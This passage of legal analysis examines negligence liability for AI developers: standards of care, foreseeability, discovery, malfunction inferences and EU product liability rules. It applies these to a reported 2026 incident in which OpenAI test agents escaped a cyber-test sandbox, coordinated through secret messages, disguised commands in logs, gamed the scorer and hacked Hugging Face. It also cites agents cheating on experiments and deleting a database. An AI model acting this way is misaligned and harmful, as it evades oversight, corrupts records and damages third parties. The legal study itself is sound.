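*Safety headcount* depends on whom the company counts. A company could double the number by moving the engineers who maintain its content filters into a department with "safety" in its name. Headcount can also understate how much work gets done. The August study's automated researchers cost roughly $4 an hour each, while its human researchers were paid $150 an hour, so a team of five people might now run more experiments than a team of fifty did a few years ago.

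*The share of computing power* spent on safety can fall while the amount rises. If safety computing grows from 10 units to 30 while the company's total grows from 100 to 600, the share drops from 10% to 5%. A company could raise its share by counting the computers that run its customers' content filters as safety computing, or by repeating experiments that teach it nothing. Chen and colleagues caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved a similar tactic, in which an agent reran the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance.

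*Papers* are now very easy to produce. Each of those 1,601 attempts came with a short paper that had an abstract and at least five references. Counting papers also penalises a company that keeps an important finding secret for good reason, for example because publishing it would help attackers.

*Spending* does not measure what the company achieved. About 2,400 examples improved the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, while the published training methods for Tülu 3 and Llama 2-Chat used roughly 300,000 and more than 1.4 million human or machine preferences between pairs of answers. The comparison is uneven, because the Claude model had already received some alignment training and the study measured only ten failures. Still, the agents' larger training sets did not generally produce better scores than smaller ones, so a court should not assume that a company with a bigger data budget took more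 care.

These figures are most useful when they are very low or change suddenly. A company that assigned nobody to safety research can't have done much of it, and a company that halved its safety team a month before release should have to explain why. A figure can also serve as a benchmark if the company committed to it in advance. If a developer promised to use a tenth of its computing power for safety and used only a fiftieth, the jury could compare the two without deciding what the right share was.

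### A professional standard of care

Courts could supply the missing benchmark by judging AI developers as the law judges doctors and lawyers. Choi explains that these professionals owe *customary care*, meaning they are liable only if they depart from an established practice in their field. Where the field is divided, a professional may follow a minority school of thought. Choi thinks this standard arguably suits AI development better than ordinary reasonable care, because methods are changing quickly and experts have not agreed on the best ones.

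Under this standard, the court would hear experts testify about what developers do, and would not have to calculate how large a penalty for destructive commands should be. Choi expects this testimony to make more of the industry's practices public. The court could still condemn practices that no school of thought defends. Choi suggests compiling lists of the worst ones, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code and releasing it without checking for broad changes in behaviour might now belong on such a list.

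A professional standard might also help plaintiffs who lost only money, since Choi notes that the usual bar on recovering purely economic loss does not apply to professional malpractice. It would help the rental firms less if courts let only a developer's own clients sue for malpractice.

A standard based on professional custom works less well where practices are secret. Surgeons train in one another's hospitals and publish their techniques, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and most of the people who know their methods work for them. Each company could present its own method as a respectable school of thought. If all of them did too little, they would all still meet the standard, whereas a jury applying ordinary reasonable care could find the whole industry careless.

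Choi considers two stricter standards. Some scholars would make companies that hold people's data *fiduciaries*, which must put those people's interests ahead of the companies' own. Others might want developers to owe *utmost care*, as innkeepers and railways do to their customers. Choi doubts that engineers would know what to do differently under either standard. Professional status could also bring malpractice insurance and licensing, although the insurance does not yet exist and Choi does not think licensing is essential.

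A court could use these standards to decide how much care was due, but none of them would change what the records show. The court would still have to find out what the developer did and whether doing more would have prevented the harm.

### What the developer could have foreseen

A defendant is liable in negligence only for harm that it could reasonably have foreseen. Courts can consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant had a duty, whether it breached that duty, and whether the harm was too remote from the breach (*proximate cause*). Foreseeability matters especially for AI agents because a developer can often say truthfully that nobody predicted the exact sequence of events.

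In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines a hospital agent that wrongly lowers a heart patient's priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The family would say that a scheduling agent could obviously make a dangerous mistake, while the developer would describe the particular chain of errors and say that no one could have expected it. Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from this unpredictability, because they helped create it through *abstraction choices*, which are design decisions that favour accuracy and efficiency over people's ability to understand and predict the system.

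Abungu would relax foreseeability mainly at the duty stage. Courts would treat it as foreseeable that an autonomous agent may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, without asking whether the developer could have predicted the specific error. They would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause. Abungu limits the proposal to personal injury, so it would not help PocketOS or the furniture retailer. Similarly, Weil would have courts ask at the proximate cause stage whether the developer could have anticipated the general risk, and the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch thinks it is enough that the category of harm was foreseeable. Choi adds that courts have sometimes treated hijacking by a malicious third party as foreseeable.

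If courts took a broad approach to duty, more plaintiffs could establish it, but breach would still be hard to prove. The court would still have to determine what the developer knew or should have known about the risk, and much of that knowledge comes from the developer's own research.

A developer that fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024 and released it without looking for broader effects could argue that the danger was unknown at the time, because Betley and colleagues first announced their finding in February 2025. That defence would fail if the developer's own researchers had seen the same effect a few months before release and written a memo about it. A developer that released such a model in late 2026 could hardly claim ignorance, though it might still say that no one could have predicted how its particular model would change. Research is beginning to weaken that reply. Zhang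 and colleagues used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

Internal research into a danger may create evidence that the company foresaw the harm, whereas a company that never investigated can say it did not know. The plaintiff can answer that a reasonably careful developer would have investigated, but she must then prove how much research was required, and few benchmarks exist for that.

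## What litigation can uncover and what a court may infer

Some precautions get a low grade only because the developer holds the records. In a US lawsuit, the plaintiff can obtain many of these records through discovery, the stage in which each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. If gaps in the evidence remain, a judge may let the jury infer carelessness from the accident itself.

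The plaintiff's complaint must first survive a motion to dismiss. In federal court it must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the plaintiff usually has to rely on public information for those facts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about AI companies' testing and safety measures makes it hard to establish liability after harm, and the secrecy is greatest at this stage. Some chatbot suits have survived motions to dismiss. Ramakrishnan treats the court's refusal to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as early evidence that people harmed by egregious model behaviour will usually find enough proof of carelessness to reach a jury.

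### Preserving the evidence

The duty to preserve evidence begins once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The PocketOS founder's public statement that his company had contacted lawyers probably triggered that duty for the companies behind the agent, the model and the cloud service. Each would then have had to stop any routine deletion of relevant records, including the agent's log and any test results or staff messages about destructive commands. They arguably also had to keep a copy of the exact model version that ran that day.

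In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records. It applies if a company had a duty to keep the records, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the company was careless and the loss hurt the plaintiff's case, the judge may do only what is needed to cure that harm, for instance by letting the plaintiff tell the jury that records are missing. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company, or enter judgment against it, only if the company intended to deprive the plaintiff of them.

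In the antitrust litigation over its Android app store, a judge found in 2023 that Google had failed in its duty to preserve employee chats, many of which it had let be deleted automatically after 24 hours. The jury that later ruled against Google was told it could infer that the missing messages were unfavourable to the company. A similar instruction could decide a case about propensity testing, since staff are likely to discuss a strange test result in a chat before anyone writes a report.

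But Rule 37(e) does not cover records that a company never made, or that it deleted before it had reason to expect a suit. If a developer saves its pass rates but routinely deletes the transcripts after a month, a court may never learn how well the testers followed up odd results. It can only infer that part of the testing, and it has no grounds under the rule to punish the developer for the deletion. State courts, where many of the AI suits are pending, apply their own rules on lost evidence.

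### Documents, witnesses and the model

The main tools of discovery reach different precautions.

| Tool | What it can reveal | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Document demands | Number of runs, range of scenarios, tests dropped before release | Can settle how much testing took place, and an internal plan can supply a benchmark |
| Depositions and former employees | Effort, follow-up of odd results, precautions no outsider knew about | Can raise a precaution from inferred only to partly verified if documents support the testimony |
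| Inspection of code and training data | Explicit penalties, excluded datasets | Can settle whether the developer made a named choice, but seldom whether it chose well |
| Expert tests of the model | Failure rate in the accident scenario | None, though the results help with causation |

Federal judges limit discovery to what is proportional to the case, weighing the amount in dispute and the importance of the issues against the burden of producing the material. They also consider each side's access to the information, which favours someone suing a developer. A family suing over a death could probably get the full test records for the months before release, while a rental firm that lost a weekend's bookings might get a summary and some emails.

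Even with access, searching training data is slow. In the copyright suits that newspapers brought against OpenAI, the plaintiffs' experts searched the company's training data on machines that OpenAI provided. They had spent more than 150 hours searching by November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their work. These experts could search for text from the newspapers' own articles, but an expert checking whether a developer had trained its agent to ask before deleting files would have no exact text to look for.

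In a deposition, a witness answers a lawyer's questions under oath before trial. The plaintiff can list topics and require the company to send someone prepared to answer on its behalf. Depositions are the best way to find out why a team stopped at 300 runs, or who decided that an odd result didn't matter. The plaintiff may also learn of a precaution she couldn't have named, because her lawyer can ask an engineer what else the team considered. If the answer is a training change that managers rejected as too expensive, the plaintiff can ask to add it to her complaint.

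Former employees may be more forthcoming than current ones, and a confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse them from answering a subpoena. The defence will ask whether they bear a grudge. A memory of a test two years ago is also weak evidence of how thorough the test was, unless a document from the time supports it.

The plaintiff's expert may also get to test the model. She could run the accident scenario thousands of times on the same version, with the same instructions and settings, and measure how often the model fails. If the developer kept a variant trained differently, she could compare the two models' failure rates and apply the causation formula. Failures in these tests would not by themselves show that the developer was careless, because a careful developer can still produce a model that sometimes fails. The model might also detect that the reconstruction is a test and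 behave better than it did in the accident.

#### Trade secrets and the shortage of experts

A developer will say that its training methods and tests are trade secrets. Judges rarely refuse discovery for that reason alone, but they issue protective orders that restrict who may see the material. An expert might have to read the code on an offline computer in a lawyer's office and tell nobody but the plaintiff's lawyers what she found. The plaintiff can still use the evidence, but another plaintiff may have to seek it all over again, and courts learn little about what developers customarily do.

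A plaintiff could obtain all the documents she needs and still find no expert to explain them to the jury. Protective orders often let a company object to an expert who works for a competitor, which would exclude many of the people who could interpret a developer's records. Ramakrishnan doubts that enough others would be willing to testify. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the independent organisations that test models, and he thinks many of the staff there probably still hold shares in those companies. The organisations also rely on the companies to give them access to models voluntarily, and academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

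#### Internal investigations

After a serious accident, the developer will probably have its lawyers direct the investigation. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to employees' communications with company lawyers during an internal investigation, but held that the underlying facts remain open to discovery. The plaintiff can ask an engineer what he saw in the test results but not what he told the company's lawyer about them. A separate rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation, although a plaintiff with a strong enough need can sometimes get the factual parts.

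Privilege is therefore a bigger obstacle to learning how a company followed up after an accident than to learning how it tested the agent before release. Run logs from ordinary engineering work do not become privileged just because someone later sends them to a lawyer. But the best explanation of why the agent failed may be in the lawyers' privileged report, in which case the plaintiff has to pay her own expert to work it out again. Privilege can also affect what companies write down, as researchers have found in data security.

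The jury might not hear about everything that discovery turns up. If the developer added a safeguard after the harm occurred, federal evidence rules bar the plaintiff from using that change to prove negligence. She may use it to prove that the safeguard was feasible, but only if the developer disputes its feasibility.

### Most cases settle

The evidence matters directly only if someone eventually weighs it, and only about one in a hundred federal civil cases reaches trial. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related suits. No jury decided whether Character.AI had taken reasonable care, so later courts have no benchmark from these cases for testing a chatbot.

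The cost of evidence still affects the size of a settlement. Suppose the furniture retailer has a 60% chance of recovering its $400,000 from the model's developer if it spends $150,000 on experts and document review. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers and experts, so the suit is worth $240,000 (60% of $400,000) minus $150,000, or $90,000. The retailer should accept any offer above that. If the same evidence cost $50,000, the suit would be worth $190,000.

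Ramakrishnan sees the cost and uncertainty of searching for evidence as the main obstacle to proving breach. He expects victims of egregious model behaviour to find the evidence they need if they can afford to look, but thinks this obstacle will lower their settlements and keep some of them from suing at all. He proposes treating the misbehaviour itself as evidence of breach.

### Inferring carelessness from the accident

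Courts already do this in some cases under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's upper window onto a man in the street. The man could not say what anyone in the warehouse had done wrong. The court held that barrels do not ordinarily roll out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, so the merchant had to explain the accident.

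American courts use two main versions of the test. The older one requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. The newer one requires that accidents of this type ordinarily result from negligence by a class of people that includes the defendant. Ramakrishnan thinks that control does little to distinguish careless AI developers from careful ones. He thinks the newer version works better, but he wants judges to have something more specific.

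He proposes a *malfunction inference*. A plaintiff who proves that a model behaved in a clearly faulty way could take the question of breach to the jury without expert testimony or any other evidence of carelessness. The jury could still decide for the developer. A stronger form would also shift the burden of persuasion, so the jury would have to find a breach unless the developer proved it had probably taken reasonable care. The difference matters most for precautions graded "inferred only". If nobody can establish how deep the testing was, the developer is likely to win under the ordinary rule and lose under the stronger form.

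Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. A model malfunctions under the first if it causes harm by acting much as a person would in committing a crime or an intentional tort, and under the second if it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or of third parties. The PocketOS deletion easily fits the second definition, since nobody expects a coding agent on a routine task to erase a live database and its backups. It fits the first less well because the agent wrote that it had guessed, whereas a contractor would have committed a tort if he had wiped the data deliberately, knowing he had no permission.

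The PocketOS case also had several possible culprits. An accident like that might ordinarily result from someone's negligence, but the negligent party could be whoever designed the backups, issued the key, built the agent or trained the model. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the California Supreme Court required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened. If a court treated the companies in the PocketOS case the same way, it would get four explanations from the parties who hold the records. It might hesitate because the companies, unlike a surgical team, deal with each other at arm's length, and because PocketOS itself may have been at fault.

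#### When misbehaviour is good evidence

A malfunction may reflect a developer's carelessness or a risk that no amount of care would have removed. The table assumes that reasonable care reduces a certain kind of failure to 1 in every 100,000 tasks. It shows how the chance that a given failure came from a careless developer's model depends on how often such models fail and how much of the industry's work they do.

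| Failures per 100,000 tasks with careless models | If careless models do half the tasks | If they do one task in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 10% |
| 10 | 91% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 84% |

The inference of negligence is strongest when proper care almost always prevents the failure. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a soda bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and the California Supreme Court let her rely on *res ipsa loquitur*. The court relied partly on evidence that the industry had an almost infallible test for hidden flaws in new bottles. No propensity test of an AI model is nearly as reliable as that test.

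Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction supports a strong inference that the developer either failed to use a precaution that would have detected a highly significant risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. This is persuasive when the behaviour appears readily in testing. But an egregious malfunction can also be very rare, and a developer would need about 300,000 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. A jury can therefore infer little from a malfunction's severity about whether care would have prevented it, although a careful developer should have tested hardest for the worst failures.

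The number of times an agent has failed is better evidence of whether its developer was careful than a single failure is. Suppose the agent has done 100,000 similar tasks, and that over that many tasks a careful developer's model would fail once on average and a careless developer's ten times. If the plaintiff's accident was the only failure, the evidence favours the developer, because a careful developer's model would fail exactly once about 37% of the time and a careless developer's about 0.05% of the time. If it was the tenth, the evidence points overwhelmingly to carelessness. A jury that hears only about the accident cannot tell which is true. The developer usually has the best count, though customers may not report every failure.

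This favours letting the plaintiff reach the jury and leaving the developer to answer with its incident records. Shifting the burden of persuasion is riskier. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, objects to a related rule under which a malfunction establishes that a product is defective. A safety measure coded to prevent a harm fails its purpose whenever the harm occurs, so every failure counts as a malfunction, however careful the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. Under Ramakrishnan's weaker form, a careful developer could avoid liability by persuading the jury that it took reasonable care. Under the stronger form, it would be liable whenever it could not prove its care, and much of that care may be hard to prove, such as the work of designing difficult scenarios.

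Ramakrishnan considers another drawback: plaintiffs who can rely on the malfunction have less reason to investigate companies and publicise what they find than plaintiffs who must prove carelessness. In the car industry, such investigations have helped bring about recalls. He answers that it is wrong to make someone with a good claim spend more money for the public's benefit, and that plaintiffs will keep investigating anyway because evidence of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages (an extra award meant to punish). The complaints against OpenAI support his prediction, since several allege that the company cut its safety testing short.

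### The dispute over causation

A malfunction inference helps a plaintiff prove breach, but she must still prove that the breach caused her injury. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. The victims would have to prove that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and Weil thinks this may be impossible. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he adds that declining to build or deploy the system does not count as such a precaution under current law.

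Weil's argument is strongest against claims that the developer tested too little, because a plaintiff may be unable to show what more testing would have found or how the developer would have responded.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts have solved similar problems before. Someone injured by a product that lacked a warning can rarely prove that she would have read and followed one. Many courts presume that she would have (the *heeding presumption*), which lets her reach the jury on fairly weak evidence of causation.

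A court could apply the same idea to a developer that tested too little. In the earlier example of a model that deleted files, the plaintiff narrowly lost because finding the problem had only a 50% chance of leading to an effective fix. If the court presumed that a developer aware of the problem would have fixed it or held the model back, the plaintiff would have to prove only that more testing would have found it, which was 93% likely. The presumption would be new in this setting, but it seems fair because a developer that skipped the tests should not gain by arguing that it would have ignored the results.

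In *Zuchowicz*, Ramakrishnan's other main example, doctors at a naval hospital prescribed Patricia Zuchowicz twice the recommended maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The defence could argue that the drug might have caused the disease even at the proper dose. Judge Calabresi's rule let the court attribute the disease to the excess dose anyway, because doctors limit doses to make harmful side effects less likely.

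Sometimes a precaution that the defendant failed to take would also have provided evidence of what happened. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan cites, a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one. Nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A plaintiff could make a similar argument against a deployer that let an agent run without a live monitor. The argument would be harder to make about a missing log, because a log that nobody reads may provide good evidence but cannot prevent harm.

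All these precedents involved a breach that was easy to verify. A missing warning is evident from the label, the prescription recorded Zuchowicz's dose, and a statute specified what the motel had to provide. Since courts relax the causation requirement more readily when the evidence of breach is strong, Ramakrishnan's answer to Weil works best for a plaintiff who complains about a missing spending cap or a skipped evaluation that the company's own rules required. It is less useful to the plaintiff Weil worries about most, who alleges that a developer's testing was too shallow.

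The plaintiff could try to combine the two doctrines by using the malfunction to prove breach and the breach to relax the standard for proving causation. The accident would then be her main evidence on both. A court that allowed this would come close to imposing strict liability, though the developer could still argue to the jury that it had been careful. Juries may reach a similar result on their own, since they usually return a verdict only on who wins, without saying how they decided each element.

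Weil would rather change the rule openly. He helped design Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, under which a victim would have to prove that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The model's developer would then be liable, and nobody would need to identify a precaution it had omitted. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil agrees with Shavell that strict liability is easier for courts to apply.

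Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would make a developer's carelessness irrelevant. If it was unclear whether an AI model had contributed to a suicide or a cyberattack, how badly the developer had behaved might still sway judges and juries. He also speculates that judges who could no longer consider carelessness might dismiss more cases for weak proof of causation.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

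The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) contains similar disclosure duties and presumptions, but for a different kind of claim. It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, and it expressly covers software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court does not have to decide whether the manufacturer was careless, so the depth of a developer's propensity testing is not an element of the claim.

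Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. This is narrower than American discovery but a considerable change for countries where litigants have had little power to demand each other's documents. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help when the evidence consists of raw test logs.

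Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but requires the court to presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the harm.

Under the European rule, a defendant that withholds evidence faces a presumption of defect even if the court makes no finding about its motives. An American federal judge, by contrast, must find that a party intended to deprive the other side of lost records before telling a jury to presume they were unfavorable to that party. The European rule is less clear about records that a company deleted before anyone sued, since Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal.

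The presumption for obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal, but the court presumes a defect rather than a breach. To rebut it, a developer would have to show that the agent was as safe as people were entitled to expect. A very low failure rate might help show this, but proof of careful testing would not be enough by itself.

Under Article 10, the court must also presume that an established defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes the defect, the causal link or both excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court must presume what the claimant cannot fully prove, provided she shows that it is at least likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works to benefit from this presumption. *Rethinking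 Robot Liability* (2026) warns against strict liability for every AI harm but acknowledges how hard it is to prove that a neural network is defective, a problem this presumption addresses. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it released the product. Proof that its own researchers looked and found nothing would not be enough, because the test is what was knowable. Member states may limit this defence.

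The directive would not help most of the victims discussed so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost data. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for business or data used for professional purposes. PocketOS, the rental firms and the furniture retailer would be excluded, but someone whose personal agent deleted her family photographs could claim.

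The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt them in national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. A model already on sale by then stays under the 1985 directive, although a later update that changes it substantially could bring it under the new one. The ground based on breached safety requirements will be of limited use at first, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027.

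European businesses harmed by an agent will have to rely on their contracts or on national fault-based law, where the depth of a developer's testing can still decide the case. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have added disclosure orders and a presumption of causation to fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

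## The grading applied to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and outside researchers examined many of the agents' records, so there is unusually good evidence for testing the grading.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant the test environment to be isolated from the internet, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents got out of the environment and, between 11 and 13 July, gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private code and data. According to OpenAI's incident report, most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company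 never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. Two of the three work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the investigation found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for ways to fool the test's automated scorer.

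OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another and getting around limits on their internet access, and some used Hugging Face login keys that other people had exposed online. An internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the cyber test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber testing on 7 July.

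### Eight precautions

OpenAI's incident report supports the answers in this table unless a cell names another source.

| Precaution | Did OpenAI take it? | How much, and how well? | How much was due? | Would it have prevented the attack? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sharing one login among test runs | Not until 5–6 July | Many runs shared a login by design | Least privilege, which OpenAI calls a core fundamental | Doubtful, since the attack came after the change | Readily verified |
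| A second, independent network barrier | OpenAI lists it among later changes | Settings records would show what each barrier blocked | No settled rule for AI test environments | Probably, if it held | Partly verified |
| Suspending cyber tests until staff had explained the earlier break-ins | No | Testing resumed two days after the 5 July discovery | OpenAI's internal response plan may say | Yes, while it lasted: Wijk and colleagues trace the attack to runs launched from 7 July | Partly verified |
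| Monitoring agents' recorded reasoning during research tests | Mostly not; OpenAI focused on internal coding agents | Deployment records would show the coverage | OpenAI's practice with coding agents is a comparison, not a rule | OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff over a day earlier | Partly verified |
| Removing tasks that no model had solved | No | 198 of 898 tasks were unsolved | No settled rule | It would probably have reduced the risk | Partly verified |
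| Running tests with the software and instructions used in products | No | Saved settings would show what was missing | No settled rule for tests | Early experiments suggest a large reduction in risk | Partly verified |
| Testing the research model's tendency to attack infrastructure | OpenAI built a test for this afterwards; other tests may have touched on it | OpenAI does not describe any earlier work | No settled rule | Unknown | Inferred only |
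| Training the model not to cheat or probe its surroundings | OpenAI says it fixed most of the cheating methods it saw | Only OpenAI's word | No settled rule | Unknown; Wijk and colleagues did not examine training | Inferred only |

The shared login has the highest grade but would probably not win the case, because OpenAI removed it from new test runs before the attack and agents still got out. A plaintiff could argue that the harm had already begun, because OpenAI trained the research model while agents were using the service to communicate. But she would have to prove what the model learned in training, which is much harder than proving who shared a login.

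Suspending the tests has the strongest causal link to the attack, but the benchmark for judging that precaution is uncertain. If OpenAI's existing incident response plan required a halt after agents took administrator control of an internal service, a court could readily verify the precaution, so a plaintiff should ask for the plan early. Without such a rule, the jury would have to weigh the burden of delaying a test against the risk of another break-in. The plaintiff should also avoid pleading only that OpenAI should have stopped the 27 June run, because OpenAI could have stopped that run and still launched the runs in which agents attacked Hugging Face.

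The claim about monitoring depends on what staff would have done with an alert. The people who responded on 27 June linked the suspicious activity to the test and let it continue. OpenAI now expects teams to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A plaintiff would do better to plead the monitor and a stopping rule together.

#### Unsolved tasks and a hundredfold reduction

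The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is good evidence that unsolved tasks contributed to the misbehaviour. But some of them may be merely very hard, and removing those would have made the test worse at measuring a model's greatest abilities.

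OpenAI also found, in preliminary experiments, that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions used in products. For a single agent, the causation formula gives

(100 − 1) / 100 = 99%.

That would easily satisfy a court if one agent had caused the harm. But about 700 agents joined this attack, and one hundredth of 700 is seven. Seven agents might have been enough to cause the harm, or they might have failed. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A plaintiff would need an experiment that repeated the whole test with many agents, rather than a failure rate for one.

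#### What the training review found

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed records from millions of training and evaluation runs. It found that some tasks had rewarded agents for cheating or gaining unauthorised access, and that both behaviours increased during training runs that contributed to the incident. This disclosure gives a plaintiff a specific fault to allege, but it does not show how hard OpenAI had tried to prevent the problem or whether other developers did more.

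CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. If so, much of the relevant care falls under the table's last two rows, which a court would have the most trouble judging. The Decoder reports that METR has said a full investigation, including tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

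### What the reports can prove

Wijk and colleagues investigated what the agents did, not how careful OpenAI was. They spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that, apart from the redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the causes in training and the planned remedies. The table's answers about precautions therefore depend almost entirely on OpenAI's account.

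A plaintiff can generally use a company's statements against it in court, so she could use OpenAI's account of the 27 June alert. But California, like the federal courts, would not let her offer the safeguards OpenAI added later as proof of negligence. OpenAI would usually need witnesses or the underlying records to prove the parts of its report that help its defence.

The two reports also appear to conflict about the records. OpenAI says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had disguised some of their commands or the results. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors used records other than those transcripts, but a court would have to find out whether they did. Tool-call records are weaker evidence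 if an agent can tamper with the software that makes them.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. These records can help establish what the agents did to Hugging Face without relying on the agents' own transcripts.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI has a serious answer to a charge of carelessness. A developer needs to know what its models can do before it can choose suitable safeguards, and a test with every safeguard switched on might conceal a dangerous ability. The agents had no direct internet access, and they escaped partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws in another company's software. OpenAI calls the attack the first known unauthorised attack by a group of automated agents. As in *Blyth*, OpenAI could argue that nobody had enough experience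 of the danger to know which precautions would work.

The earlier incidents weaken this defence but don't defeat it. The activity in May was much smaller in scale, and much of it involved agents looking for files they needed for their tasks. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the agents' messages in early July. But its responders had found the improvised message board on 27 June, and the law generally treats what employees learn in their jobs as known to their employer. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but this isn't an admission of negligence because courts don't judge negligence by hindsight.

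OpenAI also argues that the safeguards in its products would have detected the dangerous activity. That argument would help it against a customer who claimed the products were unsafe. In a suit over the Hugging Face attack, however, the plaintiff could reply that OpenAI had effective safeguards and chose to run a dangerous test without them. OpenAI would then have to explain which safeguards it had to turn off to measure the models' abilities. A filter that blocks hacking would obviously interfere with that measurement, but it is less clear why OpenAI would need to leave out an instruction to stay within bounds.

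### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, but on 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which prohibits intentionally accessing computers and obtaining information from them without authorisation. LASST claims the right to enforce that prohibition through California's Unfair Competition Law. The suit is not a negligence claim.

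LASST says that, as far as it knows, it was not a victim of the hack. It claims it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, if it did not spend that time on the lawsuit. The parties may therefore argue over LASST's right to sue before they argue about OpenAI's precautions.

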